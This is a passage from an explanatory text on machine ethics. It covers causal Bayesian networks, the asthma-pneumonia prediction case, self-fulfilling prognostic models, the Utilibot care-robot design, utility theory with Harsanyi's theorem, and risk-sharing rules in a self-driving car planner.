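| x8 | The trolley is heading for the second group | x6 |

The probability of any complete combination of values is the product of one entry from each variable's table:

P(x1, …, x8) = P(x1) P(x2) P(x3 | x1) P(x4 | x1, x2, x3) P(x5 | x3, x4) P(x6 | x5) P(x7 | x6) P(x8 | x6)

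This is the network's factorisation, and it reduces the number of probabilities a designer must supply from 255 to 22. Eight true-or-false variables have 256 combinations, but the last probability follows from the other 255 because they all add up to 1.

Stenseke gives no probabilities, so the following are invented for a dry day. Enough operators, meaning at least two, are at work on 90% of ordinary days but only 30% of holidays. The operators are stressed 20% of the time when there are enough of them and 60% of the time when there are too few. With enough operators, a trolley runs away on 0.1% of calm days and 0.5% of stressful ones. With too few, the figures are 0.5% and 2%. Averaging over stress gives a 0.18% chance of a runaway trolley with enough operators and 1.4% with too few. Averaging over staffing then gives about 0.3% on an ordinary day and 1% on a holiday. The risk more than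 triples on a holiday only because fewer operators tend to be at work.

Stenseke's factorisation is flawed because it makes a collision depend only on the lever, whether or not a trolley has run away. Adding arrows from x5 to x7 and x8 fixes this but requires four more probabilities. Suppose that a runaway trolley heads for the first group unless someone pulls the lever, and that the operators pull it in 80% of such emergencies. The probability that a trolley heads for the first group is then about 0.06% on an ordinary day and 0.2% on a holiday.

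We can also use the same tables to infer causes from effects. If one day in 30 is a holiday, someone who learns only that a trolley is heading for the first group should raise their probability that it is a holiday from about 3% to 11%.

### Seeing a pulled lever and pulling it

Suppose the operators also pull the lever on 0.1% of days without an emergency, to test it. An observer who sees a pulled lever on a dry holiday should then raise the probability of a runaway trolley from 1% to about 89%, since operators rarely pull it for any other reason. A robot that pulls the lever without looking at the track should leave the probability at 1%, because its own act is not evidence about the trolley.

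The robot's act is an *intervention*, which means it sets a variable's value instead of observing it. To predict the result, a programmer deletes the arrows pointing to that variable, fixes its value and leaves every other table unchanged. In the notation of Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who introduced Bayesian networks in the 1980s, pulling the lever is written do(x6 = true) to distinguish it from seeing that x6 is true. Intervening and observing give the same probability of a collision in Stenseke's original network, because it lacks the arrow that would make them differ.

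Confusing them can lead to the wrong medical treatment. Suppose half of 1,000 patients have a severe form of an illness and the other half have a mild form. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones.

| | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| Severe, untreated | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Mild, treated | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Mild, untreated | 400 | 40 | 10% |

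The treatment lowers the death rate in both severe and mild cases, but doctors mostly give it to the patients who are already in the most danger. As a result, 125 of the 500 treated patients die (25%), compared with 80 of the 500 untreated patients (16%). A machine that compared only these two rates would wrongly conclude that the treatment kills people.

To find out what treating everyone would do, the machine has to weight the death rates by how common severe illness is among all patients, not only among the treated ones:

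P(death | treated) = 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%

P(death | do(treat)) = 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%

The same calculation for treating no one gives 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10%, or 25%. At present 205 of the 1,000 patients die. Treating everyone would reduce that to 175, but a machine that used the wrong comparison would stop all treatment, and 250 would die. The expected-utility formula must therefore use the probability of an outcome if the machine performs the act, which can differ from how often that outcome followed the act in past cases.

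The correction depends on which way the arrows point, and the table alone does not show this. Suppose "severe" described a reaction that patients develop after the doctor decides whether to treat them. Every number could stay the same, but the arrow would now run from treatment to severity. If nothing else influenced both treatment and death, 25% of patients would die if everyone were treated and 16% if no one were, so the machine should stop treatment. No amount of updating on these records by Bayes's rule can distinguish the two cases, so someone has to know whether the severity came before or after the treatment.

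To make the correction, the machine also needs a record of the severity, which it won't have if doctors judged severity by looking at the patient and never wrote it down. A randomised trial avoids this problem because a coin toss decides who gets the treatment, so the causal diagram has no arrow from the patient's condition to the treatment.

### Pneumonia patients with asthma

A group of researchers met this problem in the mid-1990s, when they tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), describe what happened. The hospitals wanted to admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, also safer. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of records, a neural network gave a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived in 86% of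 such pairs, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. (Statisticians call this proportion the AUC. Guessing scores 50%.)

Another program in the project, which produced readable rules, learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The rule was true of the records because doctors usually admitted pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which was so effective that these patients died less often than others. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that was protecting them.

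The prediction could have been perfectly calibrated and still dangerous. Asthma patients did have a low risk under existing practice, so testing the prediction on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed it. But the hospitals needed to know what would happen if they intervened by sending an asthma patient home.

The medical explanation is expert judgement, not a measured effect. According to AAAS's talk summary *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors explained the rule by saying that most of these patients had probably gone into hospital at once. Slides by Caruana (2017) add that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. The difference matters because a patient sent home would lose the benefit of intensive care but keep the benefit of having seen a doctor early.

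The researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They knew several ways to correct the asthma error, such as leaving out the asthma variable, but they could not inspect the networks for similar errors. Pregnant women, for example, might also have had low death rates because doctors treated them aggressively. The project instead used logistic regression, which had the same asthma error, but anyone could see the number responsible and change it.

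Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a more accurate kind of readable model to records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11% of whom died. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The new model had a slightly higher AUC than logistic regression (0.857 against 0.843), so in this case at least, readability did not reduce accuracy.

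An expert can delete the asthma term or change it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. If the doctors are right, deleting it still leaves the risk for asthma patients too low. Choosing a better value for the term is difficult because the records contain few asthma patients who went without intensive care. Editing the model therefore replaces a misleading estimate with a doctor's guess. The guess is probably much safer, but it needs the same scrutiny as any other prior.

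### Predictions that change the outcome

Once a hospital acts on a model's predictions, its patients' outcomes depend partly on the model. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a medical centre that offers radiotherapy to people in the last stage of cancer. To spare some patients the side effects, the centre treats only those with the longest predicted survival. The model bases its predictions on how fast the tumour is growing, because patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. However, fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds the treatment from the patients it would help and gives it to patients who won't benefit.

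Suppose, using invented numbers, that the centre used to treat everyone, and 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 50% of those with fast-growing ones lived for six months. Without radiotherapy, survival in the fast-growing group falls to 30%, while survival in the slow-growing group stays at 70%. If the groups are the same size, overall survival drops from 60% to 50%. The model's AUC rises from about 0.60 to 0.70, because the groups' survival rates now differ more. An administrator who looked only at the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

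A useful model can also be mistaken for a poor one. Suppose a model identifies people at high risk of a fall, and nurses prevent half the falls those people would have had. The high-risk group's fall rate is then closer to everyone else's, so the model's AUC goes down, and an administrator might withdraw the model because of the lower AUC.

Van Amsterdam and co-authors prove when each of these happens in a simplified setting. The model divides patients into two groups, and the hospital, which previously treated either everyone or no one, now treats only one group. If the model affects outcomes, the hospital can tell from the change in AUC whether it did harm, provided the hospital also knows its old policy and which group it now treats.

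| Whom the hospital now treats | Whom it treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | No one | Harm | Benefit |
| High-risk patients | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Low-risk patients | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Low-risk patients | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

They also prove that a model calibrated on the old records stays calibrated after the hospital starts using it only if, in each group, either the treatment did not change or the treatment has no effect. A model that is calibrated both before and after has therefore not helped anyone choose a better treatment. The model in the radiotherapy example loses its calibration, because it still predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours when only 30% of them survive. This loss shows that something has changed, but a model that saved lives would also lose its calibration.

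The earlier advice to test a care robot's calibration on pooled records still works for strokes that have already begun, because calling an ambulance does not change whether the resident was having one. It fails for falls if the robot prevents some of the falls it predicts. Ben predicted that each of 200 residents had a 30% chance of falling. If nurses' visits prevented half of those falls, only 15% of the residents would fall. An engineer who lowered Ben's forecasts to 15% to match would put them below the 20% threshold for a visit, so the visits would stop and falls would rise again.

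These results come from theorems and simulations, not from patient records. In the simulations, some harmful models' AUC rose even when treatments had ordinary effects, sometimes by more than 0.1. The setting is narrow, since real hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one, and real models use more than one yes-or-no feature. The danger is still realistic, though. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that doctors already use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid treating people they expect to do badly.

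They prefer to test the model by giving a random selection of doctors access to it and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. Caruana and co-authors say that it is usually unethical to randomise patients' care just to collect better data. These positions are compatible because doctors in such a trial remain free to treat each patient as they think best. The trial would show whether the model helps patients overall, but a machine could not learn the separate effect of each treatment from it.

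### The Utilibot

A *decision network* is a Bayesian network with added nodes for the acts a machine could perform and the utilities of the outcomes. *The Utilibot Project* (Cloos, 2005) planned a home robot around one. The first version, Utilibot 1.0, would mop the floor, make tea and clean the kitchen counter without causing a fall, a fire or a poisoning. It would also watch its user for signs of a stroke, a heart attack or an irregular heartbeat, and call for help if it found any. Four software modules would share the work.

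The first network, the User Network, models the user's health. The user fills in a detailed medical questionnaire and wears a device that transmits pulse, blood pressure, temperature, breathing, blood oxygen and an electrocardiogram (a trace of the heart's electrical activity). The network's initial probabilities come from medical experts, case studies and published statistics. The robot could then use the network to estimate the probability of a stroke given, for example, an earlier stroke, high blood pressure, numbness, a suspicious heart trace and no diabetes.

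Health changes from minute to minute, so this is a *dynamic* Bayesian network, with a copy of the variables for each moment and arrows from one moment to the next. The robot updates it by particle filtering, which keeps many simulated guesses about the user's condition, drops those that fit the latest readings badly and copies those that fit well.

The second module, the Environment Network, does the same for the home. It links wet floors to falls and carbon monoxide to poisoning, and draws on a database of dangerous household products. The robot uses it to map where in the home each injury could happen and how likely it is.

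The Decision Network joins these two networks and adds the robot's possible acts. Each act has preconditions and effects. Heating water, for example, requires water and a hot stove, and produces hot water. Outcomes receive utilities from −1000 (death) to +1000 (ideal vital signs). Symptoms can combine in far too many ways to score one by one, so Cloos proposes to score separate aspects of health and combine the scores.

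Cloos thinks vital signs make the scale less arbitrary, because medicine has established what a healthy blood pressure is. That settles the top of the scale, but not how far below it each illness belongs. In one of his examples, a body temperature of 108°F means death and scores −1000, while a high fever of 104°F scores −800. A robot using these scores would rate a certain high fever the same as a 90% chance of death and a 10% chance of perfect health, because 0.9 × (−1000) + 0.1 × 1000 is also −800. Almost everyone would prefer the fever, so the designer would need to justify the spacing between scores as well as the endpoints.

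The last module, the Wellnet Planner, chooses a sequence of acts. It treats the robot's situation as a *Markov decision process*, which has a set of states, a set of acts, a probability of moving from each state to each other state under each act, and a reward for the states or moves. The next state depends only on the present state and act, so anything in the past that still matters has to be part of the present state. A *policy* gives an act for every state. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value V of a state s, if the robot acts as well as possible from then on, is

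V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

where s′ is a possible next state and R is the reward. Cloos would find the best policy by policy iteration. The planner starts with any policy, calculates the value of every state under it, switches to a better act wherever there is one, and repeats until no switch helps.

Mopping shows why a robot needs to plan ahead. Suppose a clean floor has a utility of 1 and a fall has a utility of −500. While the resident is awake, there is a 3% chance that she will walk across the wet floor and a 5% chance that she will fall if she does. Mopping now has an expected utility of 1 − 500 × 0.0015, or 0.25. Doing nothing has a utility of 0, so a robot that compared only the immediate results would mop. But there is an 80% chance that she will soon take a nap, and the chance that she walks across the floor then is only 1%, which raises the expected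 utility of mopping to 0.75. Ignoring the discount, waiting has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.65, so the planner waits.

The planner's probabilities have to describe what will happen if the robot intervenes. Accident statistics record what happened when people mopped at times they chose themselves, often when everyone else was out. A robot that mops at noon could cause many more falls than those statistics suggest. Cloos would let the robot adjust its probabilities as it observes the user, and ask her questions such as whether she is about to go into the kitchen. Learning by trial and error is less suitable, because the robot would have to leave floors wet at bad times to discover how often people fall.

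In an emergency, Cloos gives the robot a high reward for finding the telephone or the patient and a large penalty for every other state. This makes the robot hurry, but the designer has chosen the response in advance, so the robot no longer works out from the patient's prospects whether calling is best. That is probably sensible for a stroke, but it would be a poor shortcut for the less obvious cases that the Utilibot is supposed to handle.

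The Utilibot was only a design. Cloos writes that the paper "sketches a potential implementation", and the survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues lists no evaluation of it. He suggested tests, such as feeding the robot simulated heart traces while the user acted out a stroke. Utilibot 1.0 was not fully utilitarian, since it considered the welfare of only one person. Only version 3.0 would consider a second person, using game theory to handle the interaction between the two.

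Looking ahead can also lead a robot to abandon someone. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) describes a hospital robot that serves three patients on a limited battery. A patient in front of it needs resuscitation. The robot has enough power to do this but not to reach its charging station afterwards, and it expects that others will probably need resuscitation later. Depending on the numbers used, a Markov decision process can recommend leaving to recharge. Baum and his co-authors think the robot should stay, partly because people who saw it turn away would stop trusting it. A designer could include that loss of trust among the predicted consequences, but they would prefer explicit rules that forbid such choices.

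### How hard the calculation can become

The number of possible plans grows very quickly with the number of acts. With four acts, each performed at most once, a robot has 15 possible sets of acts. If their order matters, as it does when one act is to put out a fire and another is to open a door, it has 64 plans. With ten acts there are 1,023 sets and nearly 10 million ordered plans. With 20 acts there are about a million sets, and a computer checking a billion ordered plans a second would need about 210 years to finish. Stenseke points out that this difficulty remains even if the robot has a perfect oracle that instantly reveals the outcome of any plan.

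Without an oracle, the robot must also calculate the probabilities. The simplest method is to add up the probabilities of every relevant combination of values for the unknown variables. This is easy for the trolley network, but 50 true-or-false variables have about a thousand trillion combinations. Cleverer methods avoid most of that work in many networks. A method that is fast for all networks is unlikely to exist, because Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in arbitrary Bayesian networks is *NP-hard*.

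A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. A method is fast in this sense if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems, but nobody has proved it. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that approximate inference is also NP-hard, so a robot cannot, in general, avoid the difficulty by accepting a rough answer.

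Stenseke concludes from these and similar results that perfect moral machines are impossible. That follows if a perfect machine must quickly find the best act in every situation a designer could describe. But the results concern worst cases and do not show that any particular network is difficult. Stenseke notes that an NP-hard problem may cause no trouble if it is small or if only one part of it makes it hard. A care robot rarely needs an exact answer, either. In the stroke example, the probability was 9.2% and the action threshold was 2.4%, so an estimate of 5% would have led to the same decision.

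The hardness results are also a weak reason to prefer human judgement. People who try to predict consequences face the same number of plans and interacting causes, and they have much less time to calculate. They manage by considering only a few options. A robot can do the same, but then it has no guarantee that the best option is among those it considers.

Inference is much easier when a network has a simple structure. If 50 true-or-false variables form a chain, with each depending only on the one before, the computer can process them in order and discard each after using it. The work is then proportional to 50 × 2², or 200, instead of a thousand trillion. The same approach works for trees and for networks that are nearly trees. For other networks, a method by Dagum and Luby gives fast approximations if no entry in the probability tables is too close to zero.

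Each restriction excludes something that a moral decision might depend on. Strokes, gas leaks and runaway trolleys all have small probabilities. If a designer rounds these up to suit the approximation method, the robot will overreact, and if the designer removes them, it will fail to predict the worst outcomes. Assuming that the robot can observe the state of the world similarly leaves out sensor errors. Utilibot 1.0 was meant to operate in a laboratory full of sensors, where an ordinary Markov decision process might be adequate, but Cloos wanted a partially observable one for version 2.0 to account for these errors. Planning in a partially observable process is generally far harder, and no algorithm can always find the best policy over an unlimited future. None of these models would include events too remote to foresee.

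Removing arrows is a tempting but dangerous way to simplify a network. If a designer drops the arrow from severity to death in the hospital example, the calculation becomes a little faster, but the robot can no longer allow for severity, and it mistakes the 25% death rate among treated patients for the effect of the treatment. A designer can safely remove an arrow only after checking that none of the robot's decisions depends on it, and that check requires the same causal knowledge as drawing the full network.

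## Putting values on outcomes and sharing out risk

The care robot can use an accurate causal network to predict that calling an ambulance will probably save the resident from brain damage, but it cannot work out from the network how much a needless call matters by comparison. In the stroke example, the designer simply chose −100 for an untreated stroke, −20 for a stroke with an ambulance on its way, −2 for a needless call and 0 for an ordinary morning. Nobody can judge whether these numbers are right until someone defines what they mean. The designer also needs a way to combine them when an act helps one person and harms another.

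### What a utility number means

The standard account comes from John von Neumann, a mathematician, and Oskar Morgenstern, an economist, who set it out in the 1940s in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. They began with a person's preferences between lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities. In the usual modern version, these preferences have to meet four conditions:

- *Completeness*: the person can compare any two lotteries.
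- *Transitivity*: someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
- *Continuity*: if Y falls between X and Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- *Independence*: if X is better than Y, then a 30% chance of X is better than a 30% chance of Y, as long as the other 70% leads to the same thing in both cases. The same holds for any other percentage above zero.

Anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some set of numbers, and those numbers are the person's utilities.

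To measure a person's utility for an outcome, an interviewer assigns any two numbers to a bad outcome and a good one, then looks for the gamble between them that the person finds exactly as good as the outcome being measured. If the numbers in the stroke example are the resident's own utilities, she finds a promptly treated stroke as bad as a 20% chance of an untreated stroke and an 80% chance of an ordinary morning. The −2 means that she would accept up to a 2% risk of an untreated stroke to avoid one needless ambulance.

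Few people would accept that. If the resident would accept only a 0.1% risk, the utility of a needless call is −0.1. The action threshold then falls from 2.4% to about 0.12%, and the robot should call an ambulance every morning because the 1% prior already exceeds that. The original utility of −2 makes sense only because most of the harm of a needless call falls on other people, such as a patient who waits longer for the crew. The resident's choices between gambles don't reflect that harm unless she cares about those people.

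The zero and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as they are on the Celsius scale. Adding 100 to every utility doesn't change any choice, so it is meaningless to say that an outcome with a utility of 80 is four times as good as one with a utility of 20.

A utility in this sense does not by itself measure welfare, meaning how well someone's life goes. Suppose a patient is indifferent between living ten more years for certain and a gamble with equal chances of 25 years and immediate death. If immediate death has a utility of 0 and 25 years has a utility of 1, ten years has a utility of 0.5. Perhaps she expects to get as much from the first ten years as from the next fifteen. Or perhaps she thinks every year is equally good, which would put the welfare of ten years at 0.4, but dislikes gambling with her life. She would make the same choices in both cases, so we can't tell from the utility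 which explanation is right. Preferences can also rest on mistakes or concern other people's welfare, as when a father accepts a serious risk to spare his daughter pain.

### Inferring values from doctors' decisions

Interviewing people about gambles is slow, and many find the questions hard to answer. In *The Estimation of the Implicit Utilities of Medical Consultants* (1970), Wilfred Card, a physician, and I. J. Good proposed inferring utilities from the decisions that experienced doctors already make. If a doctor's decisions roughly maximise expected utility, and the probabilities are known, an analyst can look for the utilities that would make those decisions best.

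Suppose a surgeon rarely operates when the probability of appendicitis is 5%, operates about half the time at 15%, and nearly always operates at 30%. The surgeon's action threshold is then about 15%. Since the threshold is c / (b + c), where b is the benefit of operating on someone who needs it and c is the harm of a needless operation, the ratio of b to c is about 85 to 15. The surgeon is acting as if the benefit is nearly six times the harm.

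Errors in the probabilities distort the inference. If the surgeon thinks the danger is 30% when the records show 15%, the ratio implied by the surgeon's belief is only about two to one. An analyst who sees the decisions but not the surgeon's beliefs cannot tell a cautious surgeon from a pessimistic one. The decisions may also reflect a shortage of beds or a fear of being sued. Even a perfect estimate would describe the surgeon's values, which might differ from the patients'. The method is still useful for finding inconsistencies, such as two surgeons in the same hospital whose implied ratios differ by a factor of ten. Engineers have since built machines that learn values from behaviour in a similar way.

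### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

John Harsanyi, a Hungarian-American economist, published the best-known argument for adding up different people's utilities in 1955. It has three premises. Each individual's preferences between lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility. So do the preferences of society, or of whoever decides on its behalf. And if every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, society is indifferent too. Harsanyi proved that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities:

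U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Here u₁ is the first person's utility, w₁ is its weight, and n is the number of people. Adding a constant does not change any choice.

An example with two people shows why society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Outcome X gives Dora a utility of 10 and Emil 0, outcome Y gives Dora 0 and Emil 10, and outcome Z gives each of them 5. Tossing a coin between X and Y gives each of them an expected utility of 5, so both are indifferent between the toss and Z, and society must be indifferent too. Society also maximises expected utility, so its utility for the toss is the average of its utilities for X and Y. Its utility for Z must therefore equal that average. The same reasoning applies to every other mixture of outcomes, and only a weighted sum meets all of these conditions.

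A rule that ranks outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off person fails the test. It gives X and Y a value of 0 each and Z a value of 5. The toss would have to be worth 0, because that is the average of X and Y, and also 5, because everyone is indifferent between the toss and Z.

The result is remarkable because none of the premises involves addition. But it allows the weights to be unequal or even negative. If society must also prefer an act whenever someone prefers it and nobody objects, every weight has to be positive. Equal weights require a further premise of impartiality and a common scale for everyone's utility.

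The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees about the probabilities. Suppose two men are about to fight a duel, and each is 85% sure that he will win. Both prefer fighting to going home, but only because at least one of them badly overestimates his chances. A machine would do better to combine the men's utilities for living and dying with its own probabilities than to follow their unanimous preference.

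### Whether the sum is utilitarian

Harsanyi thought he had given utilitarianism a new foundation. Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that Harsanyi's theorem is about von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which need not be proportional to the welfare that utilitarians add up. The economist John Weymark developed this objection in 1991.

Suppose welfare is measured from 0 to 100, and everyone's utility is the square root of their welfare. A policy that gives Dora and Emil a welfare of 49 each produces a total welfare of 98 and a total utility of 7 + 7 = 14. A policy that gives Dora 100 and Emil 9 produces more welfare, 109, but less utility, 10 + 3 = 13. A utilitarian would choose the unequal policy, but Harsanyi's sum of utilities is higher under the equal one. All of Harsanyi's premises hold in this example, so they cannot establish utilitarianism by themselves.

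Defenders of Harsanyi reply that the example assumes a scale of welfare that nobody has. It is much easier to say that Dora is better off than Emil than to say what would make one gain in welfare exactly twice as large as another. The philosopher John Broome suggested that such comparisons of size may get their meaning from how we weigh good and bad possibilities against each other under risk. Hilary Greaves argued similarly in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism* (2017) that "well-being" had no precise quantitative meaning that Harsanyi could have got wrong.

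This reply is plausible when risk attitudes are the only evidence about the size of a benefit, but weaker when there is other evidence, such as how people rate their lives or how much pain they report. A machine's designer can partly avoid the dispute but must not mix the scales, because adding one patient's pain score to another patient's utility from a gamble is not what either Harsanyi or the utilitarians propose.

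### Good's unsolved problems

Choosing the weights raises much the same difficulties that Good listed for his ethical machine, including how to compare people. If an engineer multiplies all of Emil's utilities by ten, the new values describe his preferences as well as the old ones did, but his interests dominate the sum. A common remedy is to set everyone's worst outcome to 0 and best outcome to 1. However, a person whose options range from mild boredom to mild amusement then counts as much as one whose options range from agony to good health.

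Another question was whose welfare to count. The Utilibot's first version counted only its user's, so it would have ignored a patient across town who might need the same ambulance. Including that patient changes the value of a needless call by an amount that depends on how busy the ambulance service is at the time.

Harsanyi's theorem assumes a fixed list of individuals, but many acts affect who will exist. A designer also has to decide whether later harm counts for less. At a discount of 2% a year, a death 100 years from now counts about a seventh as much as a death today. Good also asked what value to give other living things. We can't ask a hen which gambles it would accept, so someone has to estimate both its utilities and its moral weight. A tenfold error in either estimate would be hard to detect.

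### Whether a lottery can be fairer

Peter Diamond, an American economist, objected to Harsanyi's premise about society in 1967. Suppose a hospital has one kidney, and Dora and Emil need it equally. Whoever receives it gets 1 unit of utility, and the other gets 0. With equal weights, society's utility is 1 in either case. A coin toss also has an expected utility of 1, so society should be indifferent between tossing a coin and giving the kidney to Dora. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Emil a fair chance.

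Harsanyi replied that a lottery has only practical value. It may prevent bribery or spare a doctor an unpleasant choice, but without those benefits, the toss is no better than choosing directly. Many people find this hard to accept, since Emil seems to have a complaint even if nobody took a bribe.

Broome replied by describing the outcomes more fully. "Dora gets the kidney after a fair draw" and "Dora gets the kidney because a doctor picked her" are different outcomes, and the second is worse for Emil because the doctor treated him unfairly. Society can then prefer the toss without violating the axioms. A machine could do this by including the method of selection as a variable in its network. If unfairness lowers the value of an outcome by 0.1, handing Dora the kidney is worth 0.9 and the toss is worth 1. The toss would remain the better choice as long as Dora stood to gain less than 20%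 more from the kidney than Emil.

Critics worry that this reply can be used to defend expected utility against any counterexample, because its defenders can always add some feature of the situation. The worry is less serious if the designer has to decide in advance how much unfairness lowers an outcome's value and use the same figure in every case.

The remaining option is to agree with Diamond and drop the independence axiom for society, but this causes a problem when the machine can revisit its decision. Suppose the coin comes up for Dora. The machine can now give her the kidney or toss again, and if it always prefers a toss to a direct gift, it will keep tossing. To stop, it has to take into account that Emil has already had his chance, which means treating the history of the decision as part of the outcome, much as Broome recommended.

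### How rules for sharing risk diverge

Most machines distribute risks among people more often than they allocate kidneys. Suppose a machine has to choose between two acts that affect five people. Option A gives one person a 10% risk of death and the other four no risk. Option B gives each of the five a 3% risk of death.

| Rule | Option A | Option B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise expected deaths | 0.10 | 0.15 | A |
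| Minimise the highest individual risk | 10% | 3% | B |
| Minimise the average difference between two people's risks | 4 points | 0 points | B |
| Put nobody above a 5% risk | Fails | Passes | B |
| Minimise the worst harm anyone might suffer | Death | Death | Tie |

The argument for A is that it would save an average of one life in every 20 such decisions. The argument for B is that A would expose one person to 7 extra percentage points of risk so that four others could each avoid 3 points.

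The chance that somebody dies depends on how the risks are connected. If the five risks in B are independent, there is about a 14% chance of at least one death, compared with 10% in A. If the five people are on the same bus and a crash would kill them all, the chance of any death in B is only 3%. Expected deaths are 0.15 in both versions of B, so a machine that minimises expected deaths treats them alike.

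A lottery complicates the case for B. If the machine could draw lots to decide who bears the 10% risk in A, then before the draw each person's risk of death would be 2%, compared with 3% in B. All five should then prefer A with a draw, and so should anyone who cares only about the person facing the greatest risk. After the draw, however, one person again faces a 10% risk. Concern for the worst-off can therefore support either option, depending on whether the machine measures risk before or after the draw.

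Traffic is a little like such a draw, because many people drive on some days and walk on others. A rule that minimises total risk may therefore be better for nearly everyone over the years. But it may not be better for those who are never in the car, such as a child who always walks to school.

### A trajectory planner for cars

Engineers and an ethicist at the Technical University of Munich built several of these rules into software for a self-driving car. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that repeatedly generates many paths, estimates each road user's risk on every path, and follows the path with the lowest penalty score. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in 2023.

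Risk here is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. A neural network predicts the most likely path of each of the other road users, with a normal distribution around it. The planner estimates the probability of a collision by calculating how much of that distribution overlaps with the space the car would occupy. This calculation accounts only for uncertainty about how other road users will move. It assumes that the car has detected all of them and that its estimate of its own position is exact.

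Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends mainly on how abruptly a crash would change a person's speed. For road user A in a collision with road user B, the change is

Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. If a car of 1,500 kg and a lorry of 13,500 kg collide head-on at 50 km/h each, the car's speed changes by 90 km/h and the lorry's by 10 km/h. The planner turns this into harm with the formula

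H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The constants come from American crash records, and c_area depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. One set of constants applies to people in vehicles and another to pedestrians and cyclists. H is based on the probability of at least a serious injury. The formula ignores age, sex and property damage.

Geisslinger and his co-authors deliberately avoided judging whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. But scoring all serious injuries alike is also a judgement. A crash certain to break someone's leg badly could score the same as one certain to kill them, though almost nobody would be indifferent between the two in a von Neumann–Morgenstern gamble.

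The planner then combines five principles. Four of them contribute to the cost of a path:

- The *Bayes principle* lowers the average risk of all road users. The name comes from risk ethics, and the principle does not involve Bayes's rule.
- The *equality principle* lowers the average difference between two road users' risks.
- The *maximin principle* lowers the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however improbable it is.
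- The *responsibility principle* gives less weight to the risk of people who created the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule. Heavy vehicles always carry a little responsibility.

The remaining principle is a *maximum acceptable risk*. The planner rejects any path that exceeds this limit if it has a permissible alternative, so it might stay behind a group of cyclists instead of overtaking them. If every path exceeds the limit, the planner ignores comfort and progress and minimises only the risk cost. Geisslinger and his co-authors do not recommend values for the limit or for the weights of the other principles, and they want society to choose these values.

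Unlike the concern for the worst-off that favoured option B, the maximin principle depends only on the size of the harm and not on its probability, so it ranks options A and B equally. It would even rank a path with a 40% chance of a collision with a harm of 0.3 above a path with a 0.1% chance of a collision with a harm of 0.5, although the expected harm of the first path is 240 times as high.

### What the simulations found

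The ethical planner drove through 2,000 simulated scenarios from a public collection called CommonRoad, with equal weights on the Bayes, equality and maximin principles. Some scenarios came from recorded traffic, and others were written to be dangerous. The researchers compared it with a selfish planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard planner that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the car's own risks were similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but pedestrians and cyclists faced much lower risks under the ethical one. The simulated accidents gave weaker support for this benefit, since people outside the car suffered about the same total harm under both planners.

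In his doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) tested each principle separately and then in combination. He took the weights for the combination from the average answers to an online survey: 0.53 for Bayes, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for maximin. The table shows the total harm from all simulated accidents.

| Planner | The car | Other road users | Pedestrians and cyclists among them | Total |
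|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Combined, survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| No risk terms | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

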